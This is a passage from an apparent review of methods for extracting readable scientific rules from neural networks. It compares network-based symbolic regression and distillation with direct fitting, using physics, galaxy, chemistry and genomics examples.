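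Saveliev and colleagues then looked at how strongly eIF4E binds each RNA. The resistant RNAs bound more of it than the sensitive ones. This fits their explanation that RNAs with more Gs and Cs at the third position of their codons bind more eIF4E. But they didn't directly compare RNAs with many and few of these letters, so any other difference between the resistant and sensitive RNAs could explain the result. The binding data also came from the same earlier study as the resistant and sensitive labels.

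Researchers could test this rule directly because the third letter of a codon can often change without changing the protein. They could make two versions of the same RNA, one with many Gs and Cs in the third position and one with few, and compare how they respond when eIF4E is inhibited.

### Reporting what the data cannot decide

Sometimes the right result is that several rules remain possible. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a procedure for such cases. The method trains a neural network on the data, then uses the network's derivatives to check whether the problem splits into simpler parts. For x² + y³, the effect of a small change in x doesn't depend on y, so the two variables can be fitted separately. For x²y³, the effect does depend on y, but taking the logarithm turns the product into a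 sum, so the same check works.

In its more cautious mode, NestyNet sets some data aside before the search and doesn't use them to propose or improve equations. When the search ends, it finalizes the list of candidate equations and scores them on the held-out data. It starts with the simplest candidate and accepts a more complex one only if the improvement is statistically reliable.

Ibata and colleagues tried NestyNet on 120 known physics equations, with different amounts of noise added. The table gives the number of equations recovered:

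| Noise, relative to the spread of the output | Ordinary selection | Hidden-data test | Hidden-data test with more candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 103 | 110 |
| 1% | 94 | 91 | 89 |
| 10% | 56 | 54 | 62 |

This is an unusually thorough positive control. Whenever there was noise, the hidden-data test recovered slightly fewer equations than ordinary selection. Producing more candidates raised the count above that of ordinary selection at 0.1% and 10% noise, but not at 1%, and took five to eight times as much computing and additional data. The hidden-data test is more cautious, so it should accept fewer wrong equations, but these counts don't measure that.

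#### What 48 galaxies could and could not settle

Ibata and colleagues then turned to real galaxies. Astronomers can calculate the acceleration that a galaxy's gas and stars should produce and compare it with the acceleration they observe. The two are closely related, but the observed value is often larger, which most astronomers attribute to dark matter. Ibata and colleagues gave NestyNet the contributions from gas and stars separately, to see whether it would find that they act through a single sum:

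z = g_gas + Υ·g_stars

observed acceleration = F(z)

Υ converts the amount of starlight into mass, and F is an unknown function. The rule was found using 34 galaxies, and another 14 were kept for testing. Withholding whole galaxies matters because measurements from the same galaxy share errors in its distance and tilt.

The best fit was Υ = 0.56 ± 0.14, close to the roughly 0.5 that astronomers expect from studies of stars. When predicting accelerations in the withheld galaxies, a function of z alone was typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 4.5 for a neural network free to combine gas and stars in any way. Restricting the input to a single sum therefore made predictions much better.

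The network's derivatives did not reveal this sum. To find out why, Ibata and colleagues kept the real gas and star values but replaced the observed accelerations with ones calculated from a known rule. Without noise, the derivative test found the rule and recovered Υ exactly. With as much scatter as the real data have, it did not find the rule, even though the accelerations had been calculated from it. NestyNet's failure to find the sum in the real data therefore means that the data are too noisy for this test, not that gas and stars act separately. The evidence for the sum comes from fitting Υ directly and from a search over formulas, whose best candidates were g_gas + g_stars/3 and g_gas + g_stars/2.

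Five different formulas for F predicted the withheld galaxies about equally well, with differences smaller than the uncertainty, so Ibata and colleagues reported all five as possible. Reporting only the best-scoring formula would have overstated what the data support. They could still estimate how steeply F rises. A 1% increase in z raises the observed acceleration by about 0.5% at very low accelerations and by about 0.9% at the upper end of the main range they could measure.

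Ibata and colleagues chose this problem because astronomers already knew much of the answer, so their result is another positive control, this time with real noise, rather than a new discovery.

### Is the neural network necessary?

Several of these rules came from fitting a readable model directly to measurements, which raises the question of why anyone should extract rules from a network at all. Researchers disagree about how to find a rule worth testing, but both sides need measurements to test it.

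#### The case against interpreting the model

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that interpretability research interprets "the model, not the world". They cite the orbit transformer and the single-cell models whose attention reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes control one another. If a model never learned the mechanism, better tools for reading the model won't help. They propose building networks around reusable mechanisms from the start of training, rather than simply fitting readable models.

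Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, take a more moderate view. They agree that a network's individual weights and units usually correspond to nothing in nature. But a network that predicts well approximates how the outcome depends statistically on the inputs, and a suitable analysis of the whole network's behaviour can recover parts of that relationship. The analysis should use realistic combinations of inputs, because no data support the model's predictions for unrealistic ones, although these are useful for separating correlated variables inside a model, as an earlier section explained.

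Even then, the result is only an association. Freiesleben and colleagues use school grades in Portugal as an example. A model may show that students with high grades in Portuguese also tend to have high grades in mathematics, but it can't show whether better Portuguese lessons would improve their mathematics.

#### When the variables are known

Direct fitting does well when researchers have measured the outcome and can list plausible variables. Saveliev and colleagues compared SeqMaestro's readable ten-feature models with a neural network trained on the same sequences, using seven versions of their laboratory datasets. The ten-feature models were at least as accurate as the network on five of the seven. They also beat ten-feature models built from explanations of the network, and from known or newly discovered binding patterns, on six. For data like these, extracting rules from a network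 instead of fitting them directly seems to lose information with no benefit.

The experiment by Liang and colleagues is a more controlled comparison. They knew the overall form of the equation and had to recover two formulas, one for how fast the substance spreads and one for how fast it reacts. They fitted polynomials directly in two ways, and also trained a network and extracted formulas from it. The table gives the errors in the recovered formulas without noise, for one case where the true formulas were polynomials and one where they contained exponentials:

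| Method | Polynomial: spreading | Polynomial: reaction | Exponential: spreading | Exponential: reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit, using derivatives | 0.04% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 43% |
| Direct fit, using integrals | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Network | 6.9% | 31% | 4.8% | 44% |
| Formula extracted from network | 6.9% | 31% | 4.8% | 44% |

When the true formulas were polynomials, direct fitting was far better, as expected, because the researchers had given it the right kind of formula. The exponential case should have favoured the network, since no polynomial could match the true formulas exactly. Yet the network did about as well as the polynomials on spreading and much worse than one of them on reaction. These results give little support to Liang and colleagues' argument that a network provides necessary flexibility in such cases.

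#### When the data are noisy

Another argument for using a network is that it smooths out noise before the search for an equation. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) proposes using the network only to smooth the data, then fitting a sparse equation to its outputs. This should work if the network's errors are small and random.

If the network is consistently wrong, the extracted formula will be wrong in the same way. Liang and colleagues divided the formula's error by the network's and got a ratio between 0.92 and 1.01 in every setting they tabulated. This follows from the limits in the section on fidelity, since a formula that closely matches the network must be about as far from the truth as the network is. With 5% noise, the network's error for the polynomial reaction formula rose from 31% to 236%, and the extracted formula had the same error.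 They tried PySR for the extraction in the exponential case, and it made no real difference. Most of the increase in error had already occurred with 1% to 3% noise.

These networks had to infer the two formulas indirectly, from how concentrations changed over time, which makes them especially sensitive to noise. Smoothing a measured curve is an easier task, but the result is still a good reason to test a network's outputs against known values before fitting an equation to them.

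#### When the parts of the problem are hidden

The case for using a network is strongest when the equation depends on quantities that nobody measured. In the particle experiments, the data contained each particle's total acceleration but not the force from each neighbour. Tan and colleagues report that symbolic regression failed to find these forces from the raw data, while the graph network's messages made them available. In the Lorenz experiment, the network had to find three useful coordinates among ten mixed ones. Both experiments used clean simulated data and a network whose structure suited the problem.

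The experiment with ten data points is weaker evidence. The network could fill in the missing values because its training penalised departures from the known differential equation. A direct search could use the same equation to reject bad candidates, so the benefit may come more from the equation than from the network.

*Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) compared its method with direct fits on chemical data. The method chooses a graph network for the task, fits equations to the network's parts and reduces the result to a short formula. The direct fits used symbolic regression on a fixed list of descriptors.

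For the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water, the short formula had a typical error of 1.81 kcal/mol and the direct fit had 1.87. For the energy of a molecule sticking to a metal surface, the errors were 0.66 and 0.69 electronvolts. Both differences are small, and the errors were calculated on data that includes molecules used for training.

Distillation has a clearer advantage in the inputs it needs. For molecules in water, the direct fit used descriptors that chemists had designed, such as polar surface area, while distillation reached the same accuracy from basic facts about atoms and bonds. For molecules on metal, the direct fit received only averages over all atoms and bonds, which don't record which atom touches which part of the surface. Distillation kept that information, which seems to have helped when a molecule attached at more than two points. Its formula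 was closer than the direct fit to the reference value for 56 of 88 such arrangements, but for only 231 of 471 in which the molecule attached at two points. A direct fit might do as well with better descriptors of these contacts, but someone would have to design them first.

Shortening the formula for metal surfaces more than tripled its error. Before the final cuts, the distilled model had about 800 terms and an error of 0.21 electronvolts. Yao and colleagues also point out that distillation cannot recover an interaction that the network cannot represent. If the energy depends on the angle between two bonds and the network cannot represent angles, the formula will leave out that dependence too.

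#### When the model has learned from more data

A foundation model may have an advantage over these smaller networks because it has learned from far more data than a single laboratory could collect. AlphaGenome's predictions distinguished brain DNA from limb DNA much better than the best ten-feature rule fitted directly to the labels, although some of that gap may come from the extra surrounding DNA that AlphaGenome received.

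That advantage is harder to capture in a readable rule. The ten-feature rule extracted from AlphaGenome, for example, missed most of the variation in the output it was meant to explain. A researcher who has measured the outcome can fit one rule to the measurements and another of the same kind to the model's predictions, then test both on new measurements. If the rule fitted to the predictions does no better than the one fitted to the measurements, the model has not helped to find a better rule.
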